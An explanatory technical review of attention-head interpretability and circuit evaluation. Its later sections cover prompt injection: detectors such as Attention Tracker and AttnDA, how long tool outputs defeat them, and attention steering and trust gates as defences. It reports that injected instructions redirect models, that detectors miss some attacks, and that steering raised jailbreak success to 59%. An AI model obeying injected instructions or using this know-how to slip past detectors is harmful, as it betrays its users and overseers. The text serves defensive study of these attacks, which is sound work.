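These could still be one behaviour if the model represented all three kinds of token in a similar way. To check, the researchers applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The head's queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for the three behaviours. The researchers treat this as a source of hypotheses rather than proof, because vectors can differ along directions that hardly affect the attention score. They have not yet tried a stronger test, which would be to build three heads, one for each behaviour, and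 show that the three together reproduce the original head.

A description of a head's behavior can be correct but wrong about which inputs it covers. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 the same way, and judging by the feature pairs, the head seemed to handle all of them. When the researchers changed only the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. This cut-off had not appeared in the attention maps or the feature pairs.

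### An answer-selection head

The third head finds the correct option in multiple-choice questions. None of its strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions, and its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud without clusters.

QK attribution was more useful. In a function that classifies the sentiment of a text, and in a dialogue between two speakers, the key-side features marked some content as relevant, and the query-side features indicated that the model was about to produce matching content. The OV circuit then copied the marked content. Each example involved different features, but the head seems to treat them alike, as with the features close to "correct answer" in its key space. For the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature in key space were all about years.

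Luger and colleagues think this head probably has a single function, finding content marked as relevant. They aren't fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on every case. "Relevant content" is also so vague that almost any place the head attended could count as support.

### A head that avoids members of the same set

The fourth head, in a middle layer, attends mostly between places, with some people and teams. It attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. In sentences the researchers wrote, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid, and from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country listed that is outside Europe.

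The next test used 185 generated sentences, each of which listed five cities and said that all of them were in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more strongly from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If the head ignored which country each city was in, the foreign city would get the most attention about 20% of the time.

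The head's vectors showed the same preference outside these sentences. The researchers computed a query for each country and a key for each city from short neutral texts, then subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key. The cosine similarity between a country's query and the keys of its own cities averaged −0.47, compared with +0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a similarity of +0.17, so $W_Q$ and $W_K$ reverse the sign of the similarity.

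The results on ordinary text were much less tidy. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had attended from this "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written Zambian features at the "a", an example of K-composition. The weight fell to 0.08 when the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and to 0.10 when they replaced it with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital.

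The median for the 51 other African countries they tried was 0.27, which is well above 0.08, as the rule predicts, but far below 0.87. A mismatch with Zambia therefore explains only part of the attention from "Ivory". Many of the head's other examples didn't clearly fit the rule, and some had nothing to do with places. Luger and colleagues conclude that they have isolated one part of what the head does.

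### Several jobs in one head, or one job across several heads

The line-width head is polysemantic, meaning it has several unrelated functions. In attention superposition, a single function is spread over several heads, so none of them can be understood alone. A researcher who studies heads one at a time can find polysemantic heads but may never notice attention superposition.

One example of a polysemantic head is fairly well confirmed, but Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they knew of no confirmed case of attention superposition in a real language model. Their strict standard requires behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. Other heads that help the model break lines don't meet it, because each can be understood alone.

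Two papers give indirect evidence for superposition. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a simplified replacement for an attention layer. When they limited each feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that about 25% of the units in their replacement were spread over several of the original heads. One of these units, which predicts "you" by induction, was split almost equally between two heads. Both heads were already recognisable as induction heads, so this example wouldn't meet the stricter standard.

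The most direct evidence comes from a newer paper. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks a model's weights into simple components and finds that those in attention layers usually span several heads. It traces three behaviours across heads: attending to the previous token, moving information from the previous syntactic boundary, and telling two grammatical constructions apart. These findings make it hard to dismiss the idea that behaviours are distributed across heads. It is less clear that any of these behaviours are hidden in Luger and colleagues' sense, since previous-token attention, for example, is often easy to see in a single head.

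Unlike an MLP neuron, a head can also be polysemantic without superposition. A neuron writes along one direction, so if it has two meanings, later components need other neurons to tell them apart. A head can write along many directions, so it could put information about years in one and about long words in another. Luger and colleagues don't know whether the line-width head works this way.

### Proposed replacements for the head

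Heads may be the wrong unit of analysis, so three proposals replace an attention layer's heads with many simpler units, only a few of which are active at a time.

**Attention-output SAEs** are sparse autoencoders trained on the combined output of all heads in a layer, so they can capture a feature that several heads write together. Kissane and colleagues judged about 80% of the features they sampled in GPT-2 small to be interpretable, and 66% in one layer of Gemma-2B. These features describe what the layer wrote but don't explain why its heads attended where they did. Jermyn and colleagues also point out that the features are visible only at the query token.

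**Multi-token transcoders** represent both ends of the movement. An encoder measures the strength $z_{jm}$ of feature $m$ at each key token $j$, and the feature then moves to the query token $i$ through a learned mixture of the original heads' attention weights:

$$z'_{im} = \sum_{j \le i}\Big(\sum_h \ell_{mh} A^h_{ij}\Big) z_{jm}$$

Here $\ell_{mh}$ measures how much feature $m$ uses head $h$. Jermyn and colleagues trained 100,000 such features on a layer of an 18-layer model. One attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. But the transcoder takes the attention weights $A^h_{ij}$ from the original model, so it can't explain them either.

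**Low-rank sparse attention**, or Lorsa, learns its own attention weights. For Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues replaced the 32 heads in each layer with about 32,000 small ones, of which 128 are active at any token. Each small head writes along a single direction. In "36+62=", three of them moved information about the first number to the last token. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, a combination that only 36 satisfies.

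Lorsa comes closest to explaining attention, but its queries and keys are about as complicated as the original ones. Making them smaller reduced performance, so groups of 128 small heads share one full-sized set. Most of the small heads are also inactive. Each Lorsa module covers only one layer, and early attempts to find small heads that compose through queries or keys failed. Without such composition, Lorsa can't yet provide the kind of explanation that made induction heads understandable.

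All three methods also let each unit write along only one direction. That works for a task such as predicting "you", but an ordinary induction head can copy almost any word, so these methods split it into many units that might make more sense as one.

Jermyn and colleagues tried to explain the attention weights themselves by pairing each query feature with exactly one key feature. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and the method couldn't reproduce the original weights accurately with a reasonable number of active features. Splitting the weights into components may work better. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applies this approach to the heads of the name-completion circuit. In a duplicate-token head, it finds a component that is active mainly on "John" and contributes the most to the attention from the second "John" to the first.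 Ablating this component greatly reduced that attention.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit of many heads needs its own tests, even if every head in it has a well-tested description. Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for the name-completion circuit. Let $M$ be the full model, and let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference between the two names when only the circuit $C$ works normally and every other head has its average output.

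A circuit is **faithful** if it does the task as well as the full model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small. For the name circuit, this gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers scored better, at 0.1, even though it leaves out heads that are known to matter.

**Completeness** asks whether the circuit contains everything the model uses. Suppose a model has two identical routes to the answer and either is enough. A circuit with just one of them is perfectly faithful, but removing that route destroys the circuit and leaves the model unharmed. For every set of heads $K$ in the circuit, the gap

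$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should therefore be small, where $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without those heads. The name circuit seemed complete when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads. When they searched for the most damaging sets, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

**Minimality** means that every head in the circuit is needed. For each head $v$, there should be some set $K$ such that removing $v$ along with $K$ gives a very different result from removing $K$ alone, so $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large. Every head in the circuit changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a lenient threshold.

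### How well automatic methods find circuits

Finding a circuit by hand takes a long time, so many researchers now use automatic methods. *MIB* compares them by the faithfulness of the circuits they produce at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. It defines faithfulness as a ratio:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is a logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the model. The benchmark's main measure of explanation, the circuit-model distance, is the area between $f$ and 1 over all sizes, so 0 is the best score.

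Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging gradients along a path between two inputs. In a 2025 competition on the same benchmark, described by Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, one team removed connections whose estimated effect kept changing sign between samples, and another averaged the scores of several methods. These are some of the distances:

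| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Patching every connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Whole components instead of connections | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Unstable connections removed | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Several methods averaged | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

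EAP-IG was the best method on average in the original benchmark. Patching every connection did surprisingly badly on Qwen, perhaps because the researchers ran this slow method on fewer examples. It also measures the effect of one connection at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. Removing unstable connections didn't always help. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, it gave a distance of 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

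The benchmark's other measure, the area under $f$, is higher for circuits that favour the right answer more strongly. The averaged method scored 2.43 on names in GPT-2 small, so its circuits favoured the right name, on average, more than twice as strongly as the full model did. A circuit that outperforms the model may be useful for improving it, but has left out something the model does.

A circuit can also match the model's output without including all the right heads. *CircuitKIT* (2026) runs automatic methods on the name task in GPT-2 small. Three versions of EAP recovered the behaviour perfectly in a patching test but found only 60% to 67% of the known heads. With everything outside the circuit set to zero instead, the three versions scored 0.88, 0.70 and 0.22.

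Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the more faithful of two circuits of the same size is also the better one. They called a circuit better if it gave the right kind of answer more often on new prompts, which for most tasks meant the full model's answer. Among circuits from four automatic methods, the more faithful circuit was the worse one in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. The average loss was under two percentage points of accuracy, so most of these errors involved circuits of similar quality.

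The choice of ablation can make the problem far worse. For a task where the model completes a range of years, the researchers made circuits by swapping parts of a known one. The worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 4.4% of pairs when they replaced the missing signals with signals from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they used zeros. They suspect that a circuit can score well because the replacement signals happen not to disrupt it. In 96 of 100 selected errors, restoring some of the original signals corrected the ranking. They tried up to 50 restorations per error and counted a success if any one worked, so this shows that replacement signals can cause such errors, but not how often they do. Their measure of which circuit is better isn't neutral, since it also relies on signals from other prompts.

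### When two circuits are the same mechanism

Automatic methods can return a different circuit each time they run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, in which "A B C D … A B C" should continue with "D". Some circuits came from common tokens and others from rare ones. Those found on rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa, even though the circuits looked specialised. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared across most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the performance.

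The same caution applies to the prompt-specific circuits that ACC++ produces. Different connections don't by themselves show that the mechanisms differ. But those circuits also used different signals within the same heads, a difference that Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't test.

They also found that many circuit evaluations wrongly keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those that the method rejected. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A more repeatable method isn't necessarily more accurate. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents a version of EAP whose circuits overlap between runs at least as much as those of EAP-IG but aren't consistently more faithful.

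Scores also depend on the prompts used for testing. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports faithfulness for circuits found on one form of the name task and tested on others. In one comparison with EAP on GPT-2, every circuit, including the one found on three-person sentences, scored highest on ordinary two-person sentences and lowest on three-person ones.

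### What a reviewer should ask for

- A sample of the head's attention on broad text, including weaker cases, with the share that the proposed rule explains.
- A rule that someone else could apply, and its false positives and misses on text that played no part in forming it.
- Controlled edits that test the limits of the rule, such as every year from 1000 to 1999.
- A search for other heads that do the same job.
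- Circuit scores under more than one kind of ablation, with only the selected connections left intact.
- A completeness test that searches for damaging sets of heads, since random sets can miss them.
- Repeated runs of any automatic method, and a test of each circuit on the other circuits' prompts before anyone claims that the mechanisms differ.

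## Heads that attend to instructions, and their use against prompt injection

An email assistant receives its user's request and the email to be summarised as one sequence of tokens. Special tokens mark where each message begins, but the same layers process everything, so the model has to learn in training which parts to treat as instructions. An attacker can exploit this with a prompt injection, which is an instruction placed in text that the model should treat as data. The injection is called indirect if it arrives in a document, web page or tool output that the model reads for someone other than the attacker.

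A head that attends to anything worded as a command would attend to both the user's request and the attacker's instruction. To follow only the user, the model must also track where each instruction came from. Models often fail at this even in simple cases. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, gave three Llama and Qwen models a system message, in which an application's developer sets the rules, and a user message that contradicted it, for example by asking for French instead of English. The models obeyed the system message in only 4% to 18% of cases. In one failure the researchers examined, attention in the later layers concentrated on the user's instruction.

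### What instruction tuning changes

Developers usually turn a base model, which has learned only to continue text, into an assistant by training it further to follow instructions. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the components responsible for the difference between the two models by copying weights from tuned Llama models into their base versions, one component at a time.

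They first needed a way to measure whether a model had registered an instruction such as "write everything in capitals". They ran the tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction, and averaged the difference between its residual vectors at one layer and position. If $F(M)$ is the similarity between this average difference and model $M$'s own vector at the same place, the effect of component $c$ is

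$$E(c) = \frac{F(M_{\text{base}} \text{ with tuned } c) - F(M_{\text{base}})}{F(M_{\text{tuned}}) - F(M_{\text{base}})}$$

averaged over prompts. A value of 0.1 means that the component's tuned weights close a tenth of the gap between the two models on their own.

Weight patching mainly picked out MLP neurons in early layers, while copying activations from the tuned model mainly picked out heads in the middle layers. On the capitals task, ablating a few of these heads sharply lowered performance, but restoring them alone recovered little. The heads therefore seem to pass on a signal that the early neurons create. Tracing what feeds the top 20 heads turned up many of the same neurons, with an average overlap of about 35%.

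These critical heads attended much more to the instruction than the same heads in the base model did, and more than random heads in the tuned model. Tuning therefore changes what these heads attend to, even if most of the relevant weight changes are outside them. The method may underestimate the changes within the heads because it copied only their query and output matrices, not the key and value matrices, which several heads share in many models. The prompts also contained no competing instruction, so the experiment doesn't show that these heads distinguish a trusted instruction from an injected one.

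### Attention Tracker

In some heads, an injected instruction draws attention away from the original one. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) call this the distraction effect in *Attention Tracker* and use it to detect attacks. Their detector uses attention weights that the model already computes at the last token of the prompt, before generating any output.

For each head $h$, the focus score is the share of attention that goes to the instruction, out of all attention to the instruction and the data:

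$$F_h = \frac{A^h(I)}{A^h(I) + A^h(D)}$$

Here $A^h(I)$ is the head's total attention weight on the instruction tokens, and $A^h(D)$ is its total weight on the data tokens. Hung and colleagues' paper defines the score as $A^h(I)$ alone, but their published code uses the ratio, as Kawasaki and Lee (2026) point out in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*. The ratio is better because it excludes any weight the head puts on an attention sink.

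To find the heads that injections distract, the researchers used 30 ordinary sentences and the same sentences with a simple injected command at the end. They kept a head if

$$\mu_n - k\sigma_n > \mu_a + k\sigma_a$$

where $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$ are the mean and standard deviation of its score on the normal inputs, $\mu_a$ and $\sigma_a$ are the same for the attacks, and $k$ is 4. The rule favours heads that separate the two groups reliably over heads with a large average difference. Take two heads with these invented scores:

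| | Normal inputs | Attacks | Test with $k = 4$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | mean 0.80, deviation 0.03 | mean 0.40, deviation 0.05 | 0.68 > 0.60 | Keep |
| Head B | mean 0.90, deviation 0.08 | mean 0.35, deviation 0.09 | 0.58 < 0.71 | Reject |

The detector averages the focus scores of the selected heads and flags the input if the average is below a threshold. Suppose that on a new email, head A puts 0.06 of its attention on the instruction, 0.24 on the email and the rest on a sink. Its focus score is 0.06/0.30, or 0.20. If a second selected head puts 0.36 on the instruction and 0.54 on the email, it scores 0.40. The average is 0.30, so with a threshold of 0.5, the detector would flag the email.

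Researchers usually evaluate such detectors by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless inputs score 0.5 and 0.2, the attack scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

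Hung and colleagues reported AUROC values between 0.97 and 1.00 for five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on two collections of attacks. Choosing the right heads made a large difference. In Llama-3-8B, using the three of 1,024 heads that the rule kept (about 0.3%) gave an AUROC of 0.986 on one collection, while using every head gave 0.821. A stricter rule with $k = 5$ kept 0.1% of the heads and gave 0.869.

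### Attacks that succeed and attacks that fail

A model may ignore an injection in its input. In October 2026, Gupta and Tembey tested whether detectors respond to the injection itself or to its influence on the answer. They ran 2,000 attacks on each of two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, and had another language model judge whether each response did what the attacker wanted. The attacks succeeded 800 times on Qwen and 569 times on Gemma. They then compared the successful attacks, and separately the unsuccessful ones, with the same 1,000 harmless inputs.

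The table shows the AUROC for Attention Tracker and for PIShield, a probe trained on residual vectors to tell injected prompts from clean ones:

| Detector | Model | Successful attacks | Unsuccessful attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Qwen3.6 | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.794 |
| Attention Tracker | Gemma 4 | 0.887 | 0.636 | 0.707 |
| PIShield | Qwen3.6 | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.793 |
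| PIShield | Gemma 4 | 0.821 | 0.980 | 0.935 |

On Qwen, the two detectors perform almost equally well overall but catch different attacks. Attention Tracker measures how much the last token attends to the untrusted text, and the model has to attend to an injected instruction to follow it. If the model ignores the injection, the selected heads may keep attending to the user's task, so the input looks harmless. PIShield was trained to recognise that an injection is present, and an obvious injection may be easy both to recognise and to refuse. Low attention to the untrusted text is therefore weak evidence that the text is clean, but it does suggest that any attack it contains is failing.

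Attention Tracker's overall score on a benchmark also depends on how often the attacks succeed. For Qwen, it scored 0.949 on successful attacks and 0.691 on failed ones. Since 40% of attacks succeeded, the overall score was 0.4 × 0.949 + 0.6 × 0.691 = 0.794. If 90% had succeeded, the same detector would have scored about 0.92.

These results are correlations, since Gupta and Tembey did not change the attention to see whether the outcome changed. Successful attacks may also have differed from unsuccessful ones in wording or length. The researchers replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that succeeded, all made with one recipe. These strengthened attacks make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma. They can't explain the whole pattern, because they make up only 7% of the successes on Qwen, where the gap is just as large.

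### Long tool outputs

The prompts in that test were shorter and tidier than those of an agent, which calls tools and reads what they return. Kawasaki and Lee, also in October 2026, ran Attention Tracker on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides injections in tool outputs. They used the same five models as Hung and colleagues and corrected a bug in the original code that misplaced the boundaries between instruction and data.

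The average AUROC was still 0.97 on deepset, one of the original collections of single-message attacks, but it was 0.57 on AgentDojo, close to chance. On AgentDojo, Qwen2 1.5B scored 0.39, Phi-3 mini 0.50, Llama-3-8B 0.53 and Mistral 7B 0.59. Only Gemma 2 9B did well, at 0.83. In Llama, the focus scores of clean and attacked inputs largely overlapped.

Kawasaki and Lee attribute this to the length and structure of tool outputs. Length alone can lower the focus score, just as it dilutes attention in other long texts. Suppose an instruction has 20 tokens, each with an attention score 4 higher than that of every data token. With 100 data tokens, the focus score is 0.92. With 3,000, it falls to 0.27 without any attack, so a threshold set on short prompts would raise a false alarm. Hung and colleagues had found that longer data lowered the score only slightly, but AgentDojo's inputs are much longer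 than those in deepset. Neither study varied the length of a tool output while keeping everything else the same.

Length can't be the only problem, because different heads seem to matter in agents. Choosing the heads on AgentDojo examples raised Attention Tracker's average only to 0.62. Kawasaki and Lee therefore replaced the rule with a learned classifier, AttnDA, which uses every head and gives each one a weight:

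$$g = \sum_h w_h F_h \qquad w_h = \frac{\mu_a - \mu_n}{(1-\varepsilon)(\sigma_n^2 + \sigma_a^2) + \varepsilon}$$

A high $g$ indicates an attack, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents extreme weights. With $\varepsilon$ at zero, heads A and B in the earlier example would get weights of about −118 and −38. Head B now contributes, but less than the more reliable head A. Heads that attend more to the instruction during an attack get positive weights, whereas Attention Tracker always discards such heads. When the researchers trained AttnDA on AgentDojo with Qwen2 1.5B, 42% of the heads had positive weights, but on deepset nearly all the weights were negative.

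AttnDA averaged 0.94 on AgentDojo when trained on other examples from that benchmark, but only 0.62 to 0.65 when trained on a different benchmark. The attention weights therefore contain usable information about attacks on agents, but a developer needs labelled examples from the same kind of agent to extract it.

The AgentDojo results come from 51 samples, divided between training and testing. The 95% interval for the 0.94 result runs from 0.84 to 1.00 and accounts only for the choice of test samples. With so little training data, a quarter of the heads changed sign when the researchers resampled it. Another benchmark, InjecAgent, had 992 attacks but only 16 harmless inputs.

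### Why the two tests disagree

Both October studies used the ratio formula and the same rule for choosing heads, so the method doesn't explain the difference. The prompts probably explain much of it. In Kawasaki and Lee's experiments, the same models with the same selected heads went from 0.97 to 0.57 when only the data changed. Gupta and Tembey's prompts are closer to the easier case, since each puts the task and the untrusted text under separate labels in a single message. They acknowledge that this boundary may be clearer than in a real agent.

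Differences between models also seem to matter, since results on AgentDojo ranged from 0.39 to 0.83, although some of that spread could be chance with so few samples. The two studies have no model in common. Kawasaki and Lee used models from 2024 with at most 9 billion parameters, while Gupta and Tembey used models from 2026 with 26 and 35 billion. It is not yet known how the newer models would do on AgentDojo.

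A third difference is that Kawasaki and Lee did not separate successful attacks from unsuccessful ones. If most of the AgentDojo attacks failed, we would expect a low score. But Attention Tracker scored at least 0.636 on the unsuccessful attacks in the other study, so failed attacks alone probably don't explain an average of 0.57. Running the same models on both kinds of prompt and recording the outcome of every attack would largely settle the question.

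### Raising attention to chosen instructions

Attention steering is meant to prevent the distraction rather than detect it. Like DySCO's method for long documents, it changes attention scores before the softmax, in this case to favour an instruction that the user or developer has marked.

PASTA, an early method, lowers the attention scores of all tokens outside the instruction in selected heads. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) introduces SpotLight, which sets a target for the instruction's share of attention and adjusts the boost as the model writes. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) introduces InstABoost, which adds the same constant $B$ to the instruction's scores in every head. This multiplies the instruction's attention weight relative to other tokens by $e^B$.

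The three rules treat a head that ignores the instruction very differently. The table applies them to one head that gives the instruction 10% of its attention and another that gives it 0.1%:

| Method | Change to the weights before rescaling | From 10% | From 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA, in a selected head | Other tokens × 0.01 | 92% | 9% |
| SpotLight, target 30% | Instruction × (target ÷ current share) | 25% | 23% |
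| InstABoost, $e^B = 9$ | Instruction × 9 | 50% | 0.9% |

SpotLight forces the second head to spend nearly a quarter of its attention on the instruction, even if its normal job is to read the question. InstABoost leaves that head almost unchanged. (SpotLight misses its target of 30% because the weights still have to add up to one after the boost.)

Guardieiro and colleagues compared the methods on 15 tasks with Llama-3-8B. When they told the model to express an emotion, it did so in 69% of cases without steering, 82% with PASTA, 88% with InstABoost and 93% with SpotLight. On factual questions, PASTA lowered the score from 0.625 to 0.560 and SpotLight lowered it to 0.580, while InstABoost left it unchanged.

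The main side effect of boosting attention to an instruction is that the model can neglect the rest of the prompt. At a target of 40%, SpotLight made the model respond to "How do you define art?" by describing its own sadness without defining art. With InstABoost, answers stayed relevant even at a multiplier of 19. The InstABoost paper also shows that, in a simplified model of rule-following, a large enough boost must suppress information the answer needs.

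Steering strengthens whatever instruction someone marks, including a harmful one. On the study's jailbreak tasks, InstABoost raised the success rate from 0% to 59%, where success appears to mean that the model complied with a request it would normally refuse. As a defence, steering is only as reliable as the marking of the trusted text.

Zeng and colleagues tested steering on prompts where the system and user messages directly conflict. Changing the attention weights raised obedience to the system message from under 18% to between 58% and 79%, but made the model 2.4 times slower because the method can't use fast attention code. Their own method, V-Steer, edits the value vectors instead of the attention weights. In heads where the user's instruction contributes more than the system's to the first word of the answer, it multiplies the system instruction's values by 3.5 and the user's by 0.25.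 V-Steer raised obedience to as much as 92%, did better than attention steering in every setting they compared, and hardly slowed the model.

Applying V-Steer to entire messages at its default strength lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 66.1 to 57.6, because it weakened the user's question along with the rest of the message. A weaker setting lowered the score by only 1.9 points and still raised obedience from 7% to 61%. Steering every head instead of only the selected ones made repetitive, broken output 14 times as common, though it still appeared in only 0.29% of responses.

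Training can improve obedience to the system message with hardly any change in average attention. In *HIPO*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy the system message first and the user second. On conflicting prompts, the model's compliance score rose from 0.56 to 0.70, while a method that only shifted attention towards the system message reached 0.57. In the heads they measured, the system message's share of attention rose only from 82.2% to 82.7%. They had chosen heads that attend far back in the prompt, so much of this attention may go to an attention sink at the start. The average could also hide larger changes in a few heads.

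### Learning a separate setting for every head

Boosting every head by the same amount assumes that they should all favour the instruction. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, let training decide this for each head. They label every token as trusted, untrusted or part of the message template, with tool outputs normally counting as untrusted. The attention score then becomes

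$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + \log \sigma(g_{c_i c_j})$$

where $c_i$ and $c_j$ are the labels of the query and key tokens, and $g$ is a small table of numbers that the head learns. As in gated attention, $\sigma$ turns each number into a gate between 0 and 1. Suppose a head gives 45% of its attention to the user's request, 45% to an injected instruction and 10% to other tokens. A gate of 0.1 on untrusted tokens changes these shares to about 76%, 8% and 17%.

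The researchers trained only these gates, 18,432 numbers in GPT-OSS-20B, on examples where the model should follow the user and ignore an injection. They then tested the defence against adaptive attackers, using a second language model trained to write effective injections. The strongest attacker succeeded in 97% of cases against the undefended GPT-OSS-20B, 85% with SecAlign, a leading defence that retrains the model more broadly, and 10% with the gates. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 99%, 82% and 1%.

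An attacker with full access to the model's internals still succeeded half the time against the gated GPT-OSS-20B, but needed about three times as much computation. The gates barely affected ordinary question answering, but on AgentDyn, a test with changing environments, the share of tasks Llama completed fell from 33.7% to 18.3%. Some legitimate tasks also require the model to follow instructions in external text, such as a software installation guide, and a strict boundary interferes with these.

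Most gates in GPT-OSS-20B reduced attention to untrusted text, but a minority increased it. Shilov and colleagues suspected that the heads with these attention-increasing gates help the model notice attacks. They tested this by having the model summarize emails and flag any injected instructions. The original model flagged 11.0% of the injections. It flagged 28.2% with only the gates that increase attention to untrusted text, and 3.6% with only the gates that reduce it. With all the gates on, the model almost never obeyed injections, but it flagged only 3.1% of them.
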